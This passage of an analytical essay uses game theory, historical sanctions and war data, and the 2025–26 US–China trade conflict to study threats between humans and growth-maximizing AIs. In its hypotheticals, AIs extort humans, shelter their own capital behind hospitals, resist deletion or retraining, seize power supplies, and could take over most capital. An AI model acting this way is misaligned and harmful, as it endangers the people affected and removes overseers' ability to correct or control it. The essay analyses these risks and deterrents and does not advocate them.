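| Resources spent | The capital and all later growth on it | Money for the things she cares about |
| Retaliation | Lost capital or time | Lost capital, and perhaps her fragile goods |
| Lost bargaining chip | It cannot threaten the same forest again | She cannot threaten the same factory again |
| Lost trade | Slower growth | Goods and services that people may depend on |
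| Reputation | Others may fear it or refuse to deal with it | Others may hesitate to threaten her, or may come to fear her |
| Ground lost to third parties | A smaller share, and perhaps a lost race | Little, if the third party shares her values |
| Harm to people and places | None | Whatever the attack does to people near the target |

### Growth, leverage and trade

A maximizer that doubles its capital every year could have turned those 5 units into 5,120 in ten years. A payment received at the same time would have grown just as fast, so the lost growth matters only when the loss comes before the gain, as when the maximizer burns a forest to intimidate future victims.

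Burning the forest also destroys the maximizer's leverage. While the forest stands, the maximizer can demand 47.5 units from an unarmed owner for leaving it alone. Once it burns, the owner has nothing more to protect there and less reason to hold back. A threatener can reduce this loss by carrying out only part of the threat, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists among the ways to show commitment. If the forest consists of ten equal plots, the maximizer loses 0.5 units by burning one. The threat to the other nine is still worth (90 − 4.5)/2 = 42.75 units, so the maximizer gives up only 4.75 units of leverage to show it is serious.

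Lost trade matters most to a slow-growing maximizer. Suppose that trade with the forest's owner earns it 3 units a year. If its capital grows at 5% a year, it would need another 60 units to earn as much, so losing the trade forever is equivalent to losing 60 units of capital. If its capital doubles every year, the loss is equivalent to about 4 units. The loss is larger if the trade would have grown along with the maximizer.

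Each side loses the most when the threat carried out is all-out war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side having an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. But such a split may require one side to give up property to the other. A maximizer that owns 10% of the world and has an even chance of winning can expect more from fighting than from keeping what it has.

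Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, recommends compromise to rivals with different values for similar reasons, but describes one kind of agent that would rather fight. This agent has increasing returns, so twice the resources are worth more than twice as much to it. Suppose an agent's utility is the square of its share of the world. An even chance of winning 80% of the world is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to it, about the same as a guaranteed 57%. It can still reach a deal with an opponent who has linear utility and will accept anything above 40%. Two agents with squared utility cannot reach a deal, because each wants at least 57%.

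Tomasik thinks agents of this type are rare. A growth maximizer might become one if larger owners grow faster, since having twice as much now would then give it more than twice as much later.

### What bystanders gain

Suppose three owners have 100 units of capital each, and two of them destroy half of each other's capital. This leaves the fighters with 50 units each and the third owner with 100. The third owner's share of the total rises from a third to a half, while each fighter's share falls from a third to a quarter.

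A growth maximizer that cares only about its share can ignore mutual destruction when it has one rival, but not when bystanders own part of the total. In the three-owner case, it would give its opponent up to 25 units to avoid war, because fighting and giving up 25 units would both leave it with a quarter of the total. The more of the world the bystanders own, the larger the fraction of their shares the fighters lose. If two owners with 1% each fought, their shares would fall to about 0.5%.

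Each fighter's share stays at a quarter if all three owners grow at the same rate afterwards. But if the side with more resources shuts out the other, as in Sandberg's space race, the bystander might get everything. It would then have a motive to provoke the other two or sell them both weapons, unless it depended on trade with them.

A human-centered principal may care much less about losing ground in this way. She might be content for the bystander to end up with most of the world if it would also protect her forest. A maximizer would not be content with that outcome unless it is a locust that likes expansion by anyone.

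### Would an indifferent owner carry out a failed threat?

An indifferent maximizer feels no grief or guilt about burning a forest, so it loses only the 5 units it spends to do it. But it also gains nothing from the fire. Suppose the forest is worth 100 units to its owner and she has refused to pay. A malicious threatener who values each unit of her loss at a tenth of a unit gains 10 from burning the forest and spends 5, for a net gain of 5. An indifferent one loses 5. If the owner understands this, she can refuse and expect the indifferent threatener not to burn the forest.

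Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), held that the characteristic difficulty with threats is that the threatener says it will do something it would prefer not to do if the occasion arose. It therefore has to bind itself, for instance by handing the decision to a machine it cannot switch off, but then it can no longer back down if its victim refuses to give in. Resolving to be firm may not be enough. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people could ignore threats from an AI that chooses each action only for what that action will cause, because such an AI may be unable to commit in advance.

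Indifference makes the promise to spare the forest in return for payment more credible. Once the owner has paid, the maximizer has no wish to burn the forest, whereas a malicious threatener might take the money and burn the forest anyway. The maximizer may still come back and ask for more.

A maximizer with many potential victims has another reason to carry out a failed threat, which is to frighten the rest. Reinhard Selten questioned this reasoning in 1978 with his chain-store paradox, in which a chain of shops faces one local competitor after another. Each time, the chain can start a price war that hurts both sides or accept the competition. Fighting early seems like a good way to scare off later competitors.

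The same question arises for a maximizer that threatens a known number of victims in turn. After the last victim, it has nobody left to intimidate, so it won't take a loss to punish her, and she refuses its demand. Since she will refuse whatever happens, punishing the victim before her achieves nothing either, so that victim refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier victim, so they all refuse. Selten called this a paradox because it is hard to believe that a real chain store would behave this way.

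Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that the result changes if competitors see even a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. The equivalent for threats is that victims suspect the maximizer may be malicious. If it ever lets a refusal pass, everybody learns that it is merely indifferent and nobody pays it again. It would therefore punish any refusal while many victims remain, so they all pay.

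Near the end, an indifferent maximizer punishes refusals only some of the time. Let p be the probability that it is malicious, b the demand as a fraction of the threatened harm, and n the number of victims left, including the current one. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, once n is small enough for the maximizer to hesitate, the total chance that a refusal brings punishment is

p/b^(n−1).

A victim who refuses keeps what was demanded but risks the harm, so she gives in if the chance of harm is greater than b, the demand as a fraction of the harm. With n victims left, including her, this requires p, the chance of malice, to be greater than bⁿ. Suppose the demand is half the harm and the victims think there is a 10% chance of malice. Since (1/2)⁴ is about 6% and (1/2)³ is 12.5%, everyone gives in except perhaps the last three. If the chance of malice is only 1 in 1,000, everyone gives in except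 perhaps the last nine.

An indifferent maximizer therefore benefits when others suspect it of malice. If its victims could inspect its code and confirm that it is only indifferent, p would be zero and Selten's argument would apply again. *Predation and Reputation* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) develops similar models that include more detail from real markets. It responds to the view that price wars cost a firm too much, and are too unlikely to drive out its rival, to be worth starting.

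### When does a reputation earn back its cost?

Selten's argument starts from the last victim, so it doesn't work if nobody knows which victim will be the last. Punishing a refusal can then be profitable for the maximizer, even if everybody knows that it is indifferent, as long as it gets enough later payments soon enough.

If the maximizer burns the forest of the owner who can destroy 60 units of its capital, it loses 65 units in all. By the transfer formula, similar owners would each pay 22.5 units. Ignoring growth, the maximizer recovers its loss only if the fire persuades three later owners to pay who would otherwise have refused. If its capital grows at 5% a year and it meets one such owner a year, it needs four payments to break even.

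If the maximizer's capital doubles every year, it never breaks even. Next year's payment of 22.5 is worth 11.25 today, the payment after that is worth about 5.6, and even an endless series adds up to only 22.5. The maximizer would need to find a new victim every month, and would then break even after four months. It would also break even if the payments grew as fast as its capital, but then its victims would have to grow that fast too.

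Unarmed owners are much better targets. Burning one owner's forest costs 5 units, and each later owner who gives in pays 47.5. Even if the maximizer doubles its capital every year and meets one owner a year, it gains if the fire makes each later owner at least 11 percentage points more likely to pay. Counter-threats therefore make a violent reputation much more expensive to acquire. They work best against a fast-growing maximizer that rarely meets new victims.

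*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the effect of threats on third parties usually hurts the threatener, although threats can gain respect for a mafia or a school bully. Third parties may stop cooperating with the threatener, and threats become pointless if most people never give in and are quick to punish extortion.

The victim has a reputation too. If she pays, others learn that they can extract money from her, so giving in to a demand for 20 units may cost her far more than 20. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, one competitor challenges the firm repeatedly, and neither side is sure how much the other minds fighting. Both may then fight to look tough, even when each is almost certain from the start to lose money in the short run. A maximizer and a human-centered principal who expect to meet again could carry out threats against each other for this reason, even if neither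 has misjudged what the other stands to lose.

### The human-centered principal's costs

Destroying capital often hurts people who depend on it. Suppose using the principal's weapon would cost her 10 units and destroy a power station worth 60 to the maximizer. The station also supplies a town, and she would give up 30 units to spare the town a blackout. Her execution cost is then 40, so her counter-threat is worth 20 instead of 50, and she has to transfer (95 − 20)/2 = 37.5 units to the maximizer instead of 22.5. If the harm to the town is worth 50 units or more to her, the counter-threat gives her no leverage.

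An indifferent maximizer can exploit this at little loss to itself. It could run a hospital's computers in the same building as its own, or employ people at every site the principal might attack. She would then lose much more by retaliating. A principal who expects this has a reason to help the hospital find another supplier before any dispute begins.

Some moral limits are absolute. A principal may refuse to endanger the town no matter what she would save by doing so. If the maximizer knows this, she can't credibly threaten to destroy the power station. She could look for targets that nobody else needs, or threaten to stop new construction instead of destroying what already exists, though blockades and sanctions can hurt bystanders too.

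Salib and Goldstein sketch a system that would automatically cripple production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked humans. They expect this to hurt AIs badly while only modestly slowing human progress, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. The harm to humans would grow as more hospitals and utilities came to depend on AI.

Retaliation also has a credibility problem, because spending 10 units to destroy the maximizer's capital won't bring back the burned forest. But the owner may want to retaliate anyway out of anger, which makes her more like the chain that enjoys fighting in Kreps and Wilson's model. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, and that others regard retaliation as more legitimate. Her love of the forest therefore gives the maximizer something to threaten, but also makes it more plausible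 that she will retaliate at a loss.

Attachment can also make people less willing to give in. Tomasik cites research suggesting that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. A maximizer that expects payment for leaving a holy site alone may therefore be refused and have to decide whether to carry out its threat.

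An owner who needs only part of her capital for what she really cares about may be better placed than the maximizer in a war of attrition over capital. Suppose each owner has 1,000 units, and 300 of hers pay for everything she really cares about. If each destroys 100 of the other's units a year, the maximizer minds every loss equally, but she can fight for seven years before losing any of the 300 units that matter most to her.

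This works only if she can protect her household and her forest, because otherwise the maximizer will attack them first. It also assumes that neither side's capital is growing. If the maximizer's capital doubles every year, she has to destroy about half of it each year to keep it the same size. A slower-growing owner who is prepared to fight therefore has a reason to do so early. Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger as the "Thucydides Trap", in which a party that is strong now attacks one that will be stronger later.

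### Giving an AI something to lose

An AI may have little to lose because it owns nothing and expects somebody to shut it down. Under current law, AI systems are property, and Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will usually want to delete or retrain an AI whose goals conflict with the company's. Threatening such an AI with legal penalties for bad behavior has little effect, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained. This argument applies to AIs with goals of their own, but not to firms or people who want only growth, because they can already own property and make contracts.

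Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers in their model are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

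A right not to be deleted would let an AI survive if it gave up fighting, but it may not solve the problem. In one version of the model, humans still make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting. But AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone, so if the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honoring a right that costs them money.

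Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, for example, and a court could enforce the deal. Each side earns 3 units per exchange, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have got from a successful surprise attack. Because an attack would end the trade, it now has a large execution cost.

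Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies still needed each other afterwards, which may not be true of humans and very capable AIs.

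Fast growth creates another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the main model and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if an AI can double its capital every year, units it can invest now are worth much more to it than units it receives later. One exchange a day, gaining it 3 units each time and continuing forever, is worth only about 1,580 units to it today, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. It would need more than three exchanges a day to prefer trade. At a growth rate of 5% a year, one exchange every four days would be enough. The difficulty disappears if the gains from each exchange grow as fast as the AI's capital.

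Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. An AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and they choose once between trade and war. Each will trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights early, while humans could still easily control the AIs, would show that humans intend to cooperate.

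Trade also has to remain useful to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at every task. If it is short of computer chips, it may still hire people to look after its servers, because human workers don't use up chips. If it is short of energy, it has no reason to hire them, because people need energy to live. They say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. A growth maximizer that keeps doubling its energy use is likely to run short of energy.

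Property rights might also let AIs grow too powerful to fear a war. A reader commenting on a forum post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asks whether sufficiently capable AIs would soon own everything. If AIs began with 1% of all capital and doubled it every year while humans doubled theirs every two years, AIs would own 99% after about 27 years. They would then have a lot to lose, but humans might no longer be able to take it from them.

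Salib and Goldstein respond by proposing that duties accompany the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they use their computers. Fines would work once AIs had money to lose. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither rights nor duties would restrain an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing.

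In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive thinks that letting AIs own property could protect humans even after human work has become worthless. An AI without legal standing has "nothing to lose but its chains". Once AIs own property, they need everyone to respect ownership, and seizing human property would weaken that respect and so threaten their own holdings.

AIs might instead respect each other's property and seize only what humans own. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign lenders could not recover their money from anybody the Inquisition imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The confiscations damaged other people's trade, as guive's argument predicts. But the Inquisition kept the assets and used them to find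 more victims, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

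## What has happened when capital and growth were threatened?

In Nash's model, the two sides always reach a deal, but the targets of real threats often refuse. Most of the evidence on how often they refuse comes from governments, which have threatened one another's land, factories and trade many times. Nobody has yet had to bargain with an owner that wants only growth.

### Threats of military force

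Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another, such as the transfer of territory, and threatened military force if the target refused. Thomas Schelling called such threats compellent, as opposed to deterrent threats, which demand only that the target not do something. The target fully complied in 87 cases, or 41%.

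States with more military power than their targets did worse than the rest, while those that mobilized troops or held maneuvers did better.

| State making the threat | Number of threats | Target fully complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
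| Made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Sechser argues that a threatener's power gives the target an extra reason to stand firm, because giving in would do more damage to its reputation. A state that yields to a strong neighbor can expect further demands. Suppose a small state would lose 100 units in a war, and its neighbor demands a strip of land worth 20. If this were the only demand, the small state would do better to hand over the land. But if it expects five more demands of the same size, it would lose 120 units by giving in each time, so it does better to refuse the first one. A weak neighbor that could barely manage one war is less likely to make that many demands.

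A growth maximizer would struggle to convince any victim that it will stop making demands, because it always wants more. A forest owner who threatens the maximizer's factories only to protect her forest may find it easier to convince the maximizer that she will stop, because she has no reason to make a second demand once the forest is safe. Other human-centered owners may be harder to satisfy.

The table doesn't prove that this is why strong states fail. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these can't replace an analysis that considers several causes together. Strong states may demand more, or weak states may threaten only when they are fairly sure of winning. Strong states may also get easy concessions without open threats, which would leave mostly difficult cases in the data.

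The nuclear cases come closest to Christiano's example of a minority that threatens to destroy the world. Only 6 of the 33 threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded, and Sechser thinks that only one of the six, a Soviet threat against France in 1956, could plausibly have involved the use of nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds a somewhat higher success rate of 30% for nuclear threats of this type. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, suggests that nuclear threats tend to fail because using the weapons would harm the threatener too much for anyone to believe the threat, unless its own survival were at stake.

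Nash assumed that both sides could commit to carrying out their threats, but the nuclear record suggests that governments have found this very hard. An AI that could prove it had made such a commitment might gain more from its threats than governments did.

### Hurting people or defeating a plan

Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, analyzes more than thirty air campaigns, including the raids on Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He compares strategies including punishment, which means hurting civilians until their government gives in, and denial, which means wrecking the government's military plan for getting what it wants. He concludes that the way to win concessions from the air is to attack the enemy's military strategy rather than its economy, people or leaders.

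Starving a population has not worked much better than bombing as a way to make its government give in. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) describes Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway region of Biafra. Two million Biafrans starved, but Biafra held out until 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds. The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War likewise failed to turn the German public against its government, which surrendered only when it saw that its military position was hopeless.

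The failure of punishment against governments is poor evidence that people with a lot to lose are harder to coerce than the bargaining models predict. In these cases, the people who went hungry were mostly not the ones who decided whether to surrender. Pape notes that rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the burden onto opponents or people without political rights. A parent who has to choose between her savings and her own children can't do that, and she may give in much sooner.

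The record of wartime bombing is also poor evidence that attacks on capital would fail against a growth maximizer. When bombers destroy a country's steelworks, its army may be able to fight on for years with the weapons it has, and its government may still hope to win the territory it wants. A growth maximizer's plan is to expand its capital, so destroying its steelworks both punishes it, by taking something it values, and helps deny it its goal, by setting back the plan.

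Even in war, punishment and denial are hard to separate, since bombing a railway can both starve a city and strand an army. According to the defense website War on the Rocks, Pape's critics have often found his categories too mechanistic.

### Economic sanctions

Sanctions threaten a country's growth without destroying its capital. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. Some cases involved more than one target or goal, so there were 204 outcomes. They scored each outcome from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Sanctions could therefore count as a success if they made a modest contribution to a goal that the government only partly achieved.

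By this standard, 70 of the 204 outcomes, or 34%, were successes. Sanctions worked 51% of the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, but 31% when it was to change a regime and 21% when it was to stop a minor military adventure.

Friendly countries gave in more often than hostile ones. The success rate was 46% when the two sides had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral, and 19% when they were antagonistic. Hufbauer and colleagues argue that friends usually have more trade and aid to lose, and that they worry less that a concession will weaken them in later conflicts. The second explanation is close to Sechser's argument about strong states. It suggests that a growth maximizer will be hardest to coerce if it sees its opponent as a permanent enemy.

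Pape thinks that the true success rate is far lower. He reexamined the second edition of the book, which covered 115 cases and claimed 40 successes, and accepted only 5 of the 40:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
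| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

In one of the 18 cases decided by force, India imposed sanctions on the state of Hyderabad in 1948 and then conquered it in four days. In another, white rule in Rhodesia ended fourteen years after sanctions began. Pape attributes its end to a guerrilla war.

Pape's test is strict. If a government conceded soon after a military threat and long after the sanctions began, he credits the threat unless reliable statements by its leaders indicate otherwise. Hufbauer and colleagues kept their overall success rate of 34% in the third edition. They point out that sanctions were often a necessary part of a campaign that relied mainly on force. The two sides disagree partly about what sanctions are supposed to do, since Pape asks whether they work alone. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, also found statistical problems in an earlier edition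 that significantly affect its policy advice.

The six trade disputes that Pape excluded are the most relevant to growth maximizers. He left them out because a government in a trade dispute, he says, makes whatever choice it expects to maximize its wealth. A government under sanctions usually knows that it would be richer if it gave in, and decides whether its political goals are worth the money. A growth maximizer has no such political goals, so it should respond to economic threats as governments do in trade disputes. Pape accepts that economic pressure can work in these disputes, but he gives no success rate. The six cases can't be used to estimate one either, because Hufbauer and colleagues had already picked them out as successes.

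Pape gives several reasons why sanctions fail, and only some apply to a growth maximizer. He thinks nationalism often makes a population willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, but nationalism wouldn't motivate a growth maximizer. He also says modern states can reduce the damage by finding substitutes for what they can no longer buy. A growth maximizer could do this too, perhaps faster than a government.

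Most sanctions have also threatened fairly small losses. By Hufbauer and colleagues' estimates, 21 of the 40 claimed successes in the second edition cost the target less than 1% of its national product, and only six cost it more than 5%. The largest loss was about 14%, in Iran after 1951. No target came close to losing half its capital, so we can't tell from these cases how a government would respond to the threat of ruin, or whether it would behave more like a linear or a logarithmic maximizer. But the size of the loss does seem to matter. Among sanctions with modest goals in the third edition, successes cost the target twice as much on average as failures.

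### Successes that leave no record

Researchers may miss threats that work immediately. If an ambassador privately mentions a possible embargo and the other government quietly changes its policy, neither side has much reason to publicize it. Hufbauer and colleagues include some threats that were never carried out, as does Sechser, but Sechser counts only explicit demands. He notes that some of the most important deterrent threats work without being stated.

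The published success rates may therefore be too low, though private threats that fail can also go unrecorded. Suppose historians found 100 more cases to add to the 204 in the sanctions study. The success rate would rise from 34% to 56% if all 100 had succeeded, and fall to 23% if all had failed.

Datasets of threats leave out threats that were deterred before anyone made them, and this omission matters most for counter-threats against growth. For example, a maximizer might never threaten a human-centered principal who could obviously cut off its power supply, so the data would not show that her counter-threat had worked.

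### Groups that seem to have nothing to lose

Writers on terrorism have long debated whether some opponents have nothing to lose. *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), by Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, argues that terrorist groups do have something to lose. A bomber who is willing to die doesn't fear punishment, and his group may have no territory for a government to strike, but the group also depends on leaders, financiers and sympathizers, many of whom are not willing to die. Even its most committed members have political goals, which a government can threaten to put further out of reach.

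Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the southern Philippines, where the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was fighting for self-rule. They argue that the Front had a reason to keep its distance from more extreme groups, because links with them could have led the United States to act against it and hurt its chances of self-rule. Its fighters might have been willing to die for the cause, but they still didn't want it to be defeated.

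Such a group treats a bomber as expendable, and a growth maximizer can treat a single drone or warehouse in much the same way, so destroying one may not deter it. But the maximizer still wants to expand, and an opponent who can stop it from expanding threatens the goal for which it sacrifices drones and warehouses. In this respect, the maximizer is easier to threaten than a movement with religious or symbolic goals, because a blockade can't stop people from holding a belief.

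The threat also has to come with a believable promise. If a government intends to destroy a movement regardless of what the movement does, the movement gains nothing by holding back. The Front wanted something that the Philippine government could partly grant. A locust that wants every galaxy is a harder case, because its opponents can't safely give it much of what it wants. They could offer it some galaxies in return for peace, but each side would have to believe that the other would respect the border.

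### Tariffs and rare earths

In their recent trade conflict, the United States and China each threatened the other's growth. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies use in semiconductors and military equipment. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), many people saw the ban as retaliation for American limits on chip exports. The conflict grew when Donald Trump raised tariffs in 2025. The table shows the main steps.

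| Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Raised its new tariffs to 145% | Raised its new tariffs to 125% and restricted exports of seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Cut its new tariffs to 30% | Cut its new tariffs to 10% |
| September and October 2025 | Extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and threatened a further 100% tariff | Widened its rare-earth controls |
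| November 2025, after a summit in Busan | Halved a 20% tariff that it had tied to the fentanyl trade and suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspended the wider controls and the minerals ban for about a year and agreed to buy soybeans |
| November 2026 | Proposed a 20% tariff, or 40% if talks collapse | Extended its suspensions into January 2027 |

In April 2025, the United States and China carried out their tariff threats before making a deal, unlike the bargainers in Nash's model. The 145% American tariff hurt American importers as well as Chinese factories. A month later, each country cut its new tariffs by 115 percentage points. This roughly fits the formula for counter-threats, in which a measure that hurts both sides equally gives neither any leverage.

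Rare earths gave China a less costly way to put pressure on the United States. These metals are used in the magnets of electric motors, among other things, and China produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A German investor site reports in *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) that China exported 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, with only 9.6%, about 4,000 tonnes, going to the United States. China would therefore lose relatively few sales by cutting off American buyers, while a car factory without magnets may have to stop work. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says that China's export controls helped push Washington to back down in 2025.

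This complicates the contrast between forests and factories, because an opponent who controls a cheap but necessary input can interrupt production worth far more than the input. A growth maximizer may then be as easy to hurt as a forest owner, at least until it finds another supplier.

China's counter-threats did not return it to its position before the conflict. The United States kept substantial tariffs after the Busan summit, and its biggest setback came from its own Supreme Court, which struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026. The administration has been rebuilding them under a different law. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* reports that the 20% tariff the administration proposed on November 25 would bring the average effective rate on Chinese goods to about 31%, close to the level before the ruling. China had earlier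 indicated that it would accept 20%. The threat of 40% is supposed to make China keep its side of the truce, though the administration hasn't said exactly what would trigger the higher rate.

The United States and China each accuse the other of breaking promises. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but was falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In November, he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer urged China to fully carry out its commitments, and Greer singled out rare earths. China said that new American rules limiting its access to advanced AI chips through data centers abroad violated what the two leaders had agreed.

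China and the United States have also arranged to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026), a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson noted that the United States had exempted these goods from its proposed tariffs, but still asked Washington to complete its procedures so that the cuts could take effect.

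During the truce, both sides have kept the means to resume economic pressure. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organization in Washington, told Voice of America that China had only suspended its restrictions on the United States. Exporters still need licenses for these minerals and may not sell them to American military users. Each extension also has an end date, so either side can resume the pressure by letting a suspension expire.

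It is hard to say how a growth maximizer would have acted in the place of either government, because both also answer to their publics. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that a farm deal could help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Soybeans are therefore worth more to Trump in a negotiation than their market price. A growth maximizer would have no voters to please, so an opponent could not put extra pressure on it by targeting farmers. It also might not be subject to a court that could take away its main threat during the dispute.

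In early December 2026, the two governments were still preparing new measures. Chinese exporters will need permission to sell certain legged robots abroad from December 29, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from the same investor site. Trump and Xi Jinping plan to meet in Miami on December 14 and 15, before the truce expires on January 10, 2027.

China's threat to withhold rare earths may already be weakening. American officials are urging other countries to find new suppliers, and from January 1, 2027, American defense contractors will no longer be allowed to buy Chinese magnets. If China expects its customers to leave anyway, it has a reason to give up the threat in return for concessions while they still need what it sells.

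## Can an AI-run economy's growth be held at risk, and for how long?

China's hold over foreign magnet buyers weakens as they find other suppliers. A threat against an AI-run economy also weakens as the target finds alternatives, and the target may outgrow the threat as well. The best-known plan for making such threats is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that states can deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the AI projects behind them.

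### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors named their plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it might ruin everybody. Rivals who foresaw either outcome would sabotage the project before it was complete. They could probably succeed, because the most advanced AI needs large data centers that are hard to hide or protect. A state that understands this has less reason to try for dominance.

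The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the ladder clear to one another, build data centers in remote places and accept inspections. Their clearest example of grounds for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. That is probably also the fastest way for a growth maximizer to expand, so MAIM amounts to a counter-threat against growth.

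Critics have questioned almost every step. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. The red line must be impossible to get around, and rivals must be able to monitor it and explain it to each other. The attacker must be able and willing to carry out the threat. The damage must outweigh what the target would gain by ignoring the threat, and the target must take gains and losses into account when deciding.

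Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. AI progresses in small steps from helping programmers to replacing them, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Once a recursion is under way, it may be too late to react. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them, and a state can't threaten to punish something it cannot yet see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes.

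Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that threats don't need precise triggers. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

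Another objection is that sabotage only causes delay. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games that Abecassis saw, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects and both carried on more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also calls it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt progress.

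This objection is serious for someone trying to prevent superintelligence, but it matters less to someone who wants concessions from a growth maximizer, because any delay leaves the maximizer with less capital. A six-month halt sets back an owner that doubles its capital every year as much as losing 29% of that capital would.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy the program, so it may as well continue and hope they don't. A growth maximizer would have even less reason to give in. If it agreed to stop growing at 100 units, it would have 100 units forever, whereas if it refused and lost 60, it would be back at 100 within 16 months and could keep growing. The human-centered principal can avoid this problem by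 demanding that the maximizer give up less than she threatens to destroy. For example, a maximizer that would lose 60 units for burning her forest does better to leave the forest alone.

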